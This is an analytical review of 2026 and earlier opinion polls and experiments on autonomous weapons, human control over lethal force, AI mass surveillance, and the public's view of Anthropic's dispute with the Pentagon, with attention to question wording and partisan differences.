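- Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included two questions on military AI in a broad survey.
- The Economist/YouGov (2026) polled citizens in early March, and YouGov (2026) reported their answers on the Anthropic dispute.
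- Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) asked registered voters which side they took.
- Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded spoken answers to open questions and then sorted them.
- YouGov's *Technology and Society* (2026) tested public statements by Palantir, a company that sells software to the military.
- YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) asked about monitoring in general, mostly without mentioning AI.
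- Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covered civilian decisions such as hiring and parole.

Quinnipiac called random phone numbers, while most of the others surveyed people online, often through opt-in panels. Pollsters weight these samples to match the population, but weighting can't fully correct for differences between people who join panels and people who don't. A difference of a few points between surveys is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in opinion.

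| Sponsor | Pollster | Date in 2026 | Sample | Question in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | Morning Consult | 25 February | 1,976 adults | Should a human always make the final decision on lethal force? | 79% yes |
| ITIF | Morning Consult | 25 February | 1,976 adults | Is AI mass surveillance too dangerous, or necessary for safety? | 54% too dangerous, 30% necessary |
| ITIF | Morning Consult | 25 February | 1,976 adults | Does AI monitoring of Americans without a warrant violate the Fourth Amendment? | 70% yes |
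| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Morning Consult | 6–8 March | 2,200 adults | Should decisions on lethal force involve meaningful human judgment? | 75% agree, 11% disagree, 14% unsure |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Morning Consult | 6–8 March | 2,200 adults | Are you concerned that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance? | 76% concerned, 13% not, 12% unsure |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Morning Consult | 6–8 March | 2,200 adults | Do you support limits on the government's AI surveillance? | 57% support, 26% oppose, 17% unsure |
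| Demand Progress | Data for Progress | 6–8 March | 1,251 likely voters | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access to AI for military operations? | 39% agree, 53% disagree, 9% unsure |
| Demand Progress | Data for Progress | 6–8 March | 1,251 likely voters | The same, for analysing citizens' personal data? | 29% agree, 66% disagree, 6% unsure |
| The Economist | YouGov | 6–9 March | 1,563 citizens | May AI companies restrict military use, or may the military use AI as it wants? | 44% companies, 25% military |
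| Change Research | Change Research | 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters | Do you side with Anthropic or Hegseth? | 47% Anthropic, 31% Hegseth, 21% unsure |
| Quinnipiac University | Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 adults | Should the military use AI to select military targets? | 36% support, 51% oppose, 13% no answer |
| Quinnipiac University | Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 adults | Should the military use AI in surveillance for security purposes? | 45% support, 44% oppose, 11% no answer |
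| Slingshot Strategies | Slingshot Strategies | 23 March–3 April | 1,087 adults | How do you feel about the military's use of AI to find targets in Iran? | More supportive than any other response |
| YouGov | YouGov | 20–22 April | 1,120 citizens | Do you agree that AI weapons are coming and rivals won't pause? | 60% agree, 12% disagree, 29% unsure |
| YouGov | YouGov | 15–18 June | 1,003 citizens | Is collecting Americans' phone and internet data justified? | 20% justified, 59% unnecessary intrusion, 21% unsure |
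| Rutgers | PureSpectrum | 5 July–1 August | 5,154 adults | Should AI make the final call, unsupervised, on hiring, loans, college places, parole or medical priority? | Fewer than 10% yes |

### Wanting a human decision

The most popular view in these surveys is that a human should make the decision. Besides the 75% who wanted "meaningful human judgment", 73% of people in the Americans for Responsible Innovation poll supported requiring a human operator's approval before an AI system could take a life.

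The two results are almost the same, although the standards are very different. A commander who sets an area and a time limit before launching a radar-hunting munition has arguably exercised meaningful judgment. If an operator had to approve each killing, that munition could not legally attack a crewed radar on its own. Taken literally, the answers mean that about three-quarters of Americans want a stricter rule than the Pentagon's directive, which lets officials authorize weapons that attack without an operator's approval. But the poll did not explain the difference between the standards, and few respondents had probably thought about it.

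The statement about meaningful judgment was also easy to accept because the only alternative it offered was leaving the decision "entirely" to AI, which even the Pentagon's policy doesn't allow. People tend to agree with any statement a pollster reads or shows them, so a question that offered two reasonable positions might have produced a smaller majority.

In the same poll, only 57% disagreed when asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to kill, while 29% agreed and 14% were unsure. This much smaller majority may partly reflect poor wording. The question was yes-or-no, but the answers ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". It also ended with the words "without a human making the final decision", so someone in a hurry who wanted a human to decide might well have chosen "agree". Just 12% opposed requiring an operator's approval, so many of the 29%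 either misread the question or were thinking of rare exceptions.

None of this shows why people want a human involved. In the ITIF survey, 75% said AI was still too unreliable to make life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. People could agree with that whether they would never let a machine kill or would accept it once AI improves.

Questions about other subjects suggest that accuracy is only part of the reason people prefer to have a human involved. When Quinnipiac University asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted both, 14% wanted only the human and 3% wanted only the AI. Some of the 81% may have expected the two together to be more accurate still. In July, YouGov found that 73% of Americans did not trust AI to make ethical decisions and 11% did. The low support for unsupervised decisions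 in the Rutgers survey also shows that the preference for a human extends beyond weapons.

### Opposing the weapons

Support for banning or forgoing autonomous weapons depends heavily on the answer options. In the ITIF survey, 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, 49% wanted it to research but not deploy them, and 13% opposed even research. So 62% opposed deployment, fewer than the 79% who wanted a human to make the final decision. Deployment under human supervision was not an option, so it is unclear how many of the 62% would accept it.

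On another question, 71% agreed that the country should research and develop such weapons to understand them and defend against enemies who might use them, even if it never deployed them. An earlier survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that 74% favoured a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, down from 81% in 2024. Respondents had first read arguments for and against, and majorities found both sides' arguments convincing, including the claim that the weapons might reduce civilian casualties. Support for development is hard to reconcile with support for a ban, though the same person could plausibly support a treaty that binds everyone and want research to continue until there is one. Neither survey tested this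 explanation.

The Quinnipiac University question on selecting targets did not mention human involvement. Some respondents might have pictured a drone that chooses whom to kill, and others an analyst checking a target list like Lavender's. The 51% who were opposed therefore can't be counted as opponents of autonomous weapons specifically.

The wording of two questions encouraged favourable answers. In one, Slingshot Strategies told people that the military said AI had helped it identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours, at a pace "that would not have been possible without AI". It did not tell them how many of the targets were wrong. Supportive answers were the most common, although some people objected, unprompted, to civilian deaths, including those in the bombing of a girls' school.

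The Palantir statement that YouGov tested was more one-sided. In it, Palantir claimed that AI weapons are inevitable, that what matters is who builds them and why, and that America's adversaries will not stop for "theatrical debates". A campaigner for a ban could agree that rivals will build the weapons and see that as the reason for a treaty. The 60% who agreed with the statement were accepting a prediction, so we can't tell from the poll how many of them wanted the weapons.

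### Opposing mass surveillance

In the Americans for Responsible Innovation poll, 62% of people said the government should not be allowed to use AI to continuously track and analyse American citizens' communications and movements, and 24% said it should. Of all these questions, this one is the closest to mass domestic surveillance as Anthropic and its critics discuss it. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 45% supported military AI surveillance, but they were asked about surveillance "for security purposes" and weren't told who would be watched. Someone who supports spying on a foreign army but opposes spying on their neighbours could have answered yes to the Quinnipiac question and no to the other.

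Many people who reject surveillance of everyone accept it for suspects. In June, YouGov asked when the government may monitor a citizen's location by GPS. 6% said always, 60% said when the person is being investigated for a crime, and 22% said never. YouGov did not mention a court, so the 60% may include people who would let police decide for themselves. In an ITIF survey, 46% of respondents said the government should be able to use AI surveillance only on specific targets and with a warrant.

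A substantial minority accepts government surveillance of particular groups, even without suspicion of each person in them. Only 24% told YouGov it was acceptable for the government to monitor the online activity of US citizens, but 36% accepted it for Muslims, 40% for gun owners and 41% for political activists, most of whom are also citizens. Opinion was also divided on banning police face recognition, with 43% in favour and 35% against.

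The constitutional question in the ITIF survey is weaker evidence than it looks. Most people have not studied how courts apply the Fourth Amendment, and the statement suggested the answer by mentioning the amendment's protection against "unreasonable" searches. The 70% who agreed probably meant that warrantless monitoring ought to be illegal. That is still useful to know, particularly since a smaller share, 54%, called AI mass surveillance too dangerous, so some people seem to object to the lack of a warrant.

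It is also easier to express concern than to support a rule. The question on which 76% said they were concerned began with a warning from "some experts" and mentioned none who disagreed. The question on limits was also one-sided. It said they would protect "privacy and constitutional rights", but 26% still opposed them. About 60% of the same sample had little or no trust in the federal government to use AI surveillance tools without abusing them.

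In the June survey, 25% of respondents said they had held back from posting or sending something because the government might be monitoring it. This fits the studies of chilling effects, although people's memory of why they didn't post something is not very reliable.

### Backing a company that refuses

In the ITIF survey, 67% said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government disagrees. That question presented no obvious tradeoff. When the alternative was requiring companies to give the military full access for national security, 53% still said companies should be allowed to set restrictions, and 29% chose full access.

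Support is lower when a survey offers a compromise. In the Change Research survey, 42% said the company should have the right to decide, 23% wanted a compromise between the company and the military, and 17% said the military should be able to use any important American technology. The Economist's question offered no compromise, but about three in ten people chose neither side.

Americans for Responsible Innovation asked what the government should do if a company refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. 41% of respondents chose negotiating limits or safeguards, 12% chose requiring the company to allow the uses, 16% chose banning it from doing business in the country, and 31% were not sure. The poll didn't offer the simplest option, accepting the refusal and buying from another supplier, so we can't tell how many people would have preferred it.

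The Data for Progress questions were better balanced, since they gave each side's argument before asking for an opinion. But they asked about compelling companies to provide "unrestricted access", and both the compulsion and the lack of restrictions make disagreement more likely. Someone who opposed forcing Anthropic to cooperate might still be happy for the Pentagon to use a willing company's AI for the same purpose.

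People who back companies don't seem to do so because they trust them more than the military. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey from February and early March, found that 58% trusted the military at least somewhat to use technology responsibly, compared with 47% for technology companies. When ITIF asked whom people trusted most on decisions about AI, 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board, 14% each chose the military and AI companies, and 25% were unsure. In April, 52% agreed with Palantir that Silicon Valley's engineers have an obligation to take part in national defence. Many people apparently want companies to help the armed forces but keep some right to refuse.

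### What people thought of the Anthropic dispute

When ITIF polled Americans about the dispute, 56% had heard little or nothing about it and 12% had heard a lot. Among those who knew of it, 50% considered penalising Anthropic government overreach and 35% considered it necessary for national security. ITIF's memo separately lists 47% and 29%, presumably for all adults. At the time of the poll, President Trump had not yet ordered agencies to stop using Claude, so respondents were judging a threatened penalty.

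Respondents were less sure about particular penalties. On using emergency laws to force a company to comply, 45% were opposed, 35% in favour and 20% unsure. On designating a company a supply-chain risk, 30% were unsure.

Anthropic had already sued by the time of the Change Research survey. Its 16-point lead over Hegseth may partly reflect the survey's wording. Voters heard that Anthropic limits military uses "to prevent misuse", which makes the limits sound reasonable, and that Hegseth wanted companies to support national defence "without conditions". Naming Hegseth probably also led some people to answer according to their opinion of him. Voters from military families favoured Anthropic by a smaller margin, 44% to 35%. By contrast, EMI (2026), a market research company, found support evenly divided overall.

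Slingshot Strategies told respondents about Anthropic's refusal, its blacklisting and OpenAI's deal, and then asked what they thought about the use of AI in war. Opposition was the most common theme in the answers. The question's wording makes it hard to separate views about AI in war from views about how the government treated Anthropic.

### Headlines that merge different answers

The press release on the Americans for Responsible Innovation poll claims that three-quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. That is close to the result for weapons. Three-quarters were concerned about surveillance, but only 57% supported limits on it. Asked about both uses together, 66% favoured safeguards. Rocco also calls the respondents voters, although about a fifth of the sample were not.

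Demand Progress announced that voters "strongly oppose" the administration's plans to use AI for spying and war. The survey question was whether the government could compel companies to help. On military operations, 32% of voters strongly disagreed, and on personal data, 43% did, so most did not strongly oppose even compelling companies to help.

Some errors come from how others report the surveys. An opinion article in Common Dreams says Americans for Responsible Innovation found that 76% oppose forcing companies to hand over AI for surveilling citizens. The group did not ask that question. It found that 76% were concerned about surveillance. The writer may have confused this with the Data for Progress survey, in which 76% of independents and 66% of all likely voters opposed forced access.

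Change Research's own summary says support for Anthropic "holds across party lines", but Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%.

### Party, age and sex

Democrats and Republicans agree about the need for a human decision and disagree sharply about who was right in the Anthropic dispute.

| View | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision on lethal force | ITIF | 81% | 81% | 0 |
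| Warrantless AI monitoring violates the Fourth Amendment | ITIF | 74% | 71% | 3 |
| AI mass surveillance is too dangerous | ITIF | 63% | 45% | 18 |
| The government should not compel access to analyse personal data | Data for Progress | 74% | 52% | 22 |
| The government should not compel access for military operations | Data for Progress | 67% | 36% | 31 |
| Companies should be able to restrict military use | YouGov | 64% | 24% | 40 |
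| The military should not use AI to select targets | Quinnipiac University | 72% | 27% | 45 |
| Anthropic is right | Change Research | 78% | 14% | 64 |

Partisan loyalty probably explains much of the gap over Anthropic, since the company's dispute was with a Republican administration. It less obviously explains the gap on selecting targets, because that question named neither a company nor a politician. But the country was at war with Iran under a Republican president, and his supporters may have taken it as a question about his war. In the Maryland survey the year before, 77% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans had favoured a treaty against autonomous weapons.

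Republicans have also overtaken Democrats in their general confidence in AI. According to Rutgers, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in August 2026, while the Republican share rose from 45% to 56%. Majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation.

Young people oppose military AI most strongly in some surveys. In the Quinnipiac University poll, Generation Z, born from 1997 to 2008, opposed using AI to select targets by 69% to 24%. The oldest group, born before 1946, supported it by 47% to 32%. But young people are not consistently more cautious about the government. In the Data for Progress survey, 37% of voters under 45 would let the government compel access to AI for analysing citizens' data, compared with 25% of older voters. Support for compelling access for military operations barely differed by age.

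Women are more sceptical than men, though this gap is usually smaller than the one between the parties. Quinnipiac found that 29% of women and 42% of men supported AI target selection. In the Change Research survey, 48% of women and 36% of men said a company should decide how the military uses its technology. Part of the difference in support comes from uncertainty, as 15% of women and 10% of men gave no opinion on target selection.

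The share of people who are unsure ranges from 6% on compelled access to citizens' data to 31% on what to do with a company that refuses. Some of this variation comes from the survey method, because online surveys often show "not sure" as a button, which makes it easier to choose than on the phone. But the method can't explain the range within the Americans for Responsible Innovation poll, from 12% to 31%. People found it easier to say that surveillance worried them than to say how the government should treat a company that won't help with it.

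## How far the public agrees, and what changes its answers

A majority in one poll doesn't establish a consensus, because another question on the same subject may produce the opposite majority. A view can be called a consensus if at least two-thirds of people hold it, if most supporters of each main party and most people in other countries share it, and if most people still hold it when the question changes, for example to mention rivals or terrorism. The two-thirds threshold is arbitrary, but a majority that large won't disappear because a pollster changed a word or used a different panel.

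| Claim | Two-thirds of Americans? | Both main parties? | Other countries? | Holds when the question changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human should decide on lethal force | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a principle | Partly, because many people accept exceptions |
| Autonomous weapons should be banned | In one survey, on a treaty | In that survey, but not in another | Most opposed their use in 2018, with exceptions | No |
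| AI mass surveillance should be banned | No | No | Unclear | Partly, because support rises with mention of terrorism or courts |

### A human should decide on lethal force

About four in five Americans want a human to make the final decision on lethal force, with no gap between the parties. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the best recent evidence from other countries. It reports an Ipsos survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, carried out between late January and early March 2026. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant that people strongly agreed with a statement or found a use of AI completely appropriate.

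| Country | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control | Using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable | An autonomous defence system is appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6.17 | 5.65 | 4.15 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 5.73 | 4.65 |
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 5.52 | 3.89 |
| France | 6.12 | 5.39 | 4.42 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 5.43 | 4.22 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 5.71 | 4.87 |
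| United States | 6.05 | 5.15 | 4.31 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.36 | 5.06 |
| China | 5.49 | 4.98 | 4.98 |

In seven of the countries, the average for the statement about life and death was above 6, so at least two-thirds of respondents must have chosen 5 or more. The averages in Taiwan and China were lower, but still well above the scale's midpoint of 4.

Many of the same people were still fairly open to a defence system that seems to break this rule, one that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". Its average rating for appropriateness fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom. In China, the average was 4.98 both for calling lethal autonomous weapons immoral and for calling this system appropriate.

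The wording explains some of this. "Defence system" and "enemy units" may suggest missiles and vehicles more than people, and Jungherr and colleagues expect moral objections would count for more if the question described an attacking weapon. Someone might also see no conflict between the two answers if they think a commander who switches the system on, and can switch it off, still controls it.

The averages may also make the weapon look more popular than it is, because people who objected to lethal autonomy on principle were more likely to say they could not assess any of the six military uses in the survey. In France, 28.5% of people gave this response, compared with 6.6% in China.

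The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country. Americans rated analysing satellite images for enemy supply routes 5.22 on average, and identifying possible targets for air strikes 4.85. In the Quinnipiac University poll, by contrast, 51% opposed using AI to select military targets, perhaps because "select" suggests that the software makes the final choice.

The principle that a human should decide is therefore close to a consensus in these countries, but people disagree on how strictly to apply it. Many seem willing to make an exception for systems like automatic air defence, as armed forces already do.

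### Banning autonomous weapons

Campaigners have long cited a series of Ipsos polls that showed opposition to autonomous weapons in many countries. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes the 2018 survey of 18,795 people. Ipsos told respondents that the weapons would select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike the drones of the time, and asked how they felt about using such weapons in war. Overall, 61% were opposed and 22% in favour. Opposition was 60% in China, 54% in Great Britain and 52% in the United States. But Indians supported the weapons by 50% to 37%, and Israelis were split 41% to 41%.

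In *Poll shows strong opposition killer robots* (2019), Human Rights Watch took the results as a sign of rising public expectations. Opposition had been 56% in 2017, but the later survey added Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands, so the two totals are not strictly comparable. The 2026 nine-country survey did not cover India or Israel, so it can't show whether people there still differ from everyone else. It also left out Russia, Ukraine, Turkey and South Korea, where war or an arms industry might affect opinion.

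People can oppose the use of a weapon without wanting to ban it, and the answers of American Republicans show how much this distinction matters. In the summer of 2025, 75% of them told the Program for Public Consultation that they favoured a treaty against developing lethal autonomous weapons. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), the memo on the ITIF poll, reports that in February 2026 only 34% of Republicans said the weapons should be banned as too dangerous and unethical, while 48% said the United States must develop them to stay ahead of its adversaries. Some Republicans may have changed their minds in between, but the questions also differed, because Morning Consult asked people to choose between a ban and staying ahead of adversaries, whereas a treaty would bind those adversaries too.

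#### When rivals build them first

Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works on American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 48% opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. If other nations developed them first, 53% would support it and 32% would oppose it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* adds that strong support rose by 13 points, to 25%, in that scenario.

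The higher figure may be the better guide to how people would react in practice. In the same survey, 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, so a rival with such weapons would have seemed plausible to them. But Gallup did not offer a treaty as an alternative, which some respondents might have preferred.

Opinion may also have changed among the young. In 2017, 41% of Americans under 35 supported using autonomous weapons, compared with 28% of those aged 50 to 64, according to Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*. In the 2025 Gallup survey, older adults were more supportive than younger ones. Part of this reversal could be due to the questions, since Ipsos asked about using the weapons and Gallup about developing them. But young Americans were also the age group most strongly opposed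 to military AI in the 2026 Quinnipiac University poll.

### Experiments with necessity and error

Pollsters can show that answers differ between questions. Researchers can test what causes the difference by giving randomly chosen groups different information.

In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, about 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports that opposition was highest among active-duty troops, which is notable because some people had argued that only the military should make decisions about these weapons.

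Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, asked an online sample a version of Carpenter's question. Among participants given no extra information, 48% were opposed, 38% in favour and 15% unsure. Others read scenarios in which the weapons would protect American troops, were more effective than other weapons, or were no more effective than other weapons. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

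In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz had given people reasons to like the weapons but none to dislike them, such as malfunctions or civilian deaths. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he needed arguments that might weaken the opposition because he was testing how firm it was. He also expected more opposition if people heard that the weapons performed worse than other weapons. His experiment therefore shows that people can change their minds, but not which side would prevail if they heard both sets of arguments.

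Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion*, tested some of the objections directly. They gave each of 999 Americans one of five versions of a story about a UN-mandated operation against insurgents. The commander could send a remotely controlled drone or an autonomous one, and participants said which they preferred. The versions differed in how likely each drone was to misidentify its target and in what they said about responsibility for civilian deaths.

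People were generally averse to the autonomous drone, but many switched to it if its risk of error was even slightly lower. Telling them that military leaders would take responsibility made no detectable difference. A follow-up survey found only limited evidence that people who cared about human dignity were more opposed.

These results don't match the reasons people give to pollsters. *Algorithmic Aversion* cites polling in which 53% of opponents said the weapons would be unaccountable and 42% worried about malfunctions. But participants were won over by a lower risk of error, not by naming someone accountable. Many Americans may be closer to Amodei's position, that the weapons must first become reliable, than to the campaigners' position that machines should never target people. However, the participants had to compare two drones, could not call off the attack, and were given the error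 rates as established facts. In a real war, the figures would probably come from the armed forces or the manufacturer, and people might not believe them.

Most of the early experiments used American participants and often described the targets as terrorists, which may have inflated support. *Mind over Metal*, a newer experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, tested people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. It varied the risk of error and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, information about risk had a similar effect in all four countries, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. Support was highest in China, which also had close to the highest support for the defence system in the nine-country survey.

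Moral objections still have some influence on support for the autonomous defence system, but Jungherr and colleagues found that support was more strongly related to views of AI's benefits to society. People who were one standard deviation (a common measure of how much people differ) more positive about those benefits rated the system 0.74 points higher on the seven-point scale. People whose moral opposition to lethal autonomy was one standard deviation stronger rated it only 0.17 points lower. For the six military uses taken together, moral opposition had almost no relationship with support.

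People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI, perhaps because they expected rivals to use it. These correlations suggest that a scandal or a success in civilian AI could affect opinion on military AI, but they do not show that enthusiasm for AI at home or at work causes people to accept it in weapons. Jungherr and colleagues also cite a 2026 article by Horowitz and Maxey, who found that some opponents object on principle to removing humans from life-and-death decisions, while others' opposition depends on how well the weapons would work.

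### Banning AI mass surveillance

Fewer people oppose AI mass surveillance than want a human to make the decision on lethal force. In the 2026 American polls, 54% to 62% opposed it, depending on the question. Republicans were almost evenly divided in Morning Consult's survey, with 45% calling it too dangerous and 40% necessary for safety.

Support for government surveillance depends partly on its stated purpose and on whether a court has approved it. In July 2013, a few weeks after Snowden's disclosures, the Pew Research Center gave random groups of Americans different descriptions of the government's collection of phone and internet data. Support was 35% when the description mentioned fighting terrorism and 26% when it did not. Mentioning court approval raised support slightly more, from 25% to 37%, but no version won majority support.

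Police face recognition is more popular. In a 2019 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, 70% of British adults accepted its use in criminal investigations, though 55% wanted the government to restrict how police used it. In 2021 Pew found that 46% of Americans thought widespread police use would be good for society and 27% thought bad. About seven in ten also expected police to use it to track everyone's location. Some people apparently supported the technology despite expecting mass surveillance, or thought its benefits justified tracking everyone. A 2021 study by Genia Kostka and colleagues found that acceptance of face recognition was much higher in China than in Germany, with Britain and the United States in between.

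These surveys predate the newest AI, and a survey in China may overstate support for the state's technology if people fear giving a critical answer. Respondents were also rarely told that live cameras used to find one suspect scan everyone who walks past. Knowing this might have changed some supporters' answers.

In the ITIF poll, 70% of Americans considered AI monitoring without a warrant unconstitutional, but respondents agreed less on a particular rule. Only 45% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans said the government should be limited to using AI surveillance on specific targets with a warrant. Some of the others may have wanted no AI surveillance at all, so these lower figures don't mean that most people oppose warrants.

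### Public opinion and the public conscience

Humanitarian law gives public attitudes a possible legal role. The Martens clause, which dates from the Hague peace conference of 1899, concerns cases that no treaty covers. Under its modern version, in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, civilians and combatants in such cases still have the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

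Campaigners have argued that autonomous weapons offend this conscience. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* quotes the 2012 Human Rights Watch report *Losing Humanity*, which conceded there was no consensus but said many people found the idea "shocking and unacceptable". The report asked states to take those people's views into account.

Horowitz thought it was too early to use the clause this way, because opinion changed so easily with context. Carpenter answered that a survey of what people will accept under pressure does not measure their conscience. People may support torture if a pollster tells them it will stop a bomb, but that does not mean they think torture is right. Her own survey let people explain their answers. Most supporters wanted to protect their own side's forces, while opponents more often gave moral reasons. She concluded that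 public opinion was divided but that the public conscience favoured caution.

Carpenter is right that conscience and convenience are different, and Horowitz's scenarios about protecting American troops mostly tested convenience. But her distinction isn't a reason to dismiss the later experiments. Someone who switches to an autonomous drone because it is less likely to hit the wrong person may be following their conscience. If the weapons became more accurate than soldiers, the public could start to favour them as a matter of conscience.

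Lawyers also disagree about whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice cited the clause but did not conclude that using them would be unlawful in every circumstance. Another difficulty is whose conscience counts. People who regularly hear drones overhead have at least as good a claim to speak for the public conscience as people who live far from any war, but most of the experiments asked people in countries that might use autonomous weapons, and the nine-country survey did not include people in active war zones.

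*Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* examines a related moral argument that does not depend on the clause. The argument is that using these weapons is wrong because it fails to respect public opinion and accepted attitudes, whether or not it inevitably violates human dignity. This avoids some problems with the dignity argument, such as having to explain why artillery is acceptable. But the argument is only as strong as the public's revulsion, which might fade if people got used to the weapons or came to believe they were accurate.

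Public opinion bears more directly on whether a policy is democratically legitimate. So many citizens want human judgment to be required over lethal force that a government rejecting any such requirement owes its citizens an explanation. Majorities have less authority over surveillance that falls mainly on a minority. Constitutional rights exist partly to protect people the majority fears, and a poll in favour of monitoring those people would not remove their rights.

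Polls also can't establish whether oversight works. A government could technically meet the demand for a human decision by having an officer approve each target in a few seconds, but the people targeted might be no safer.
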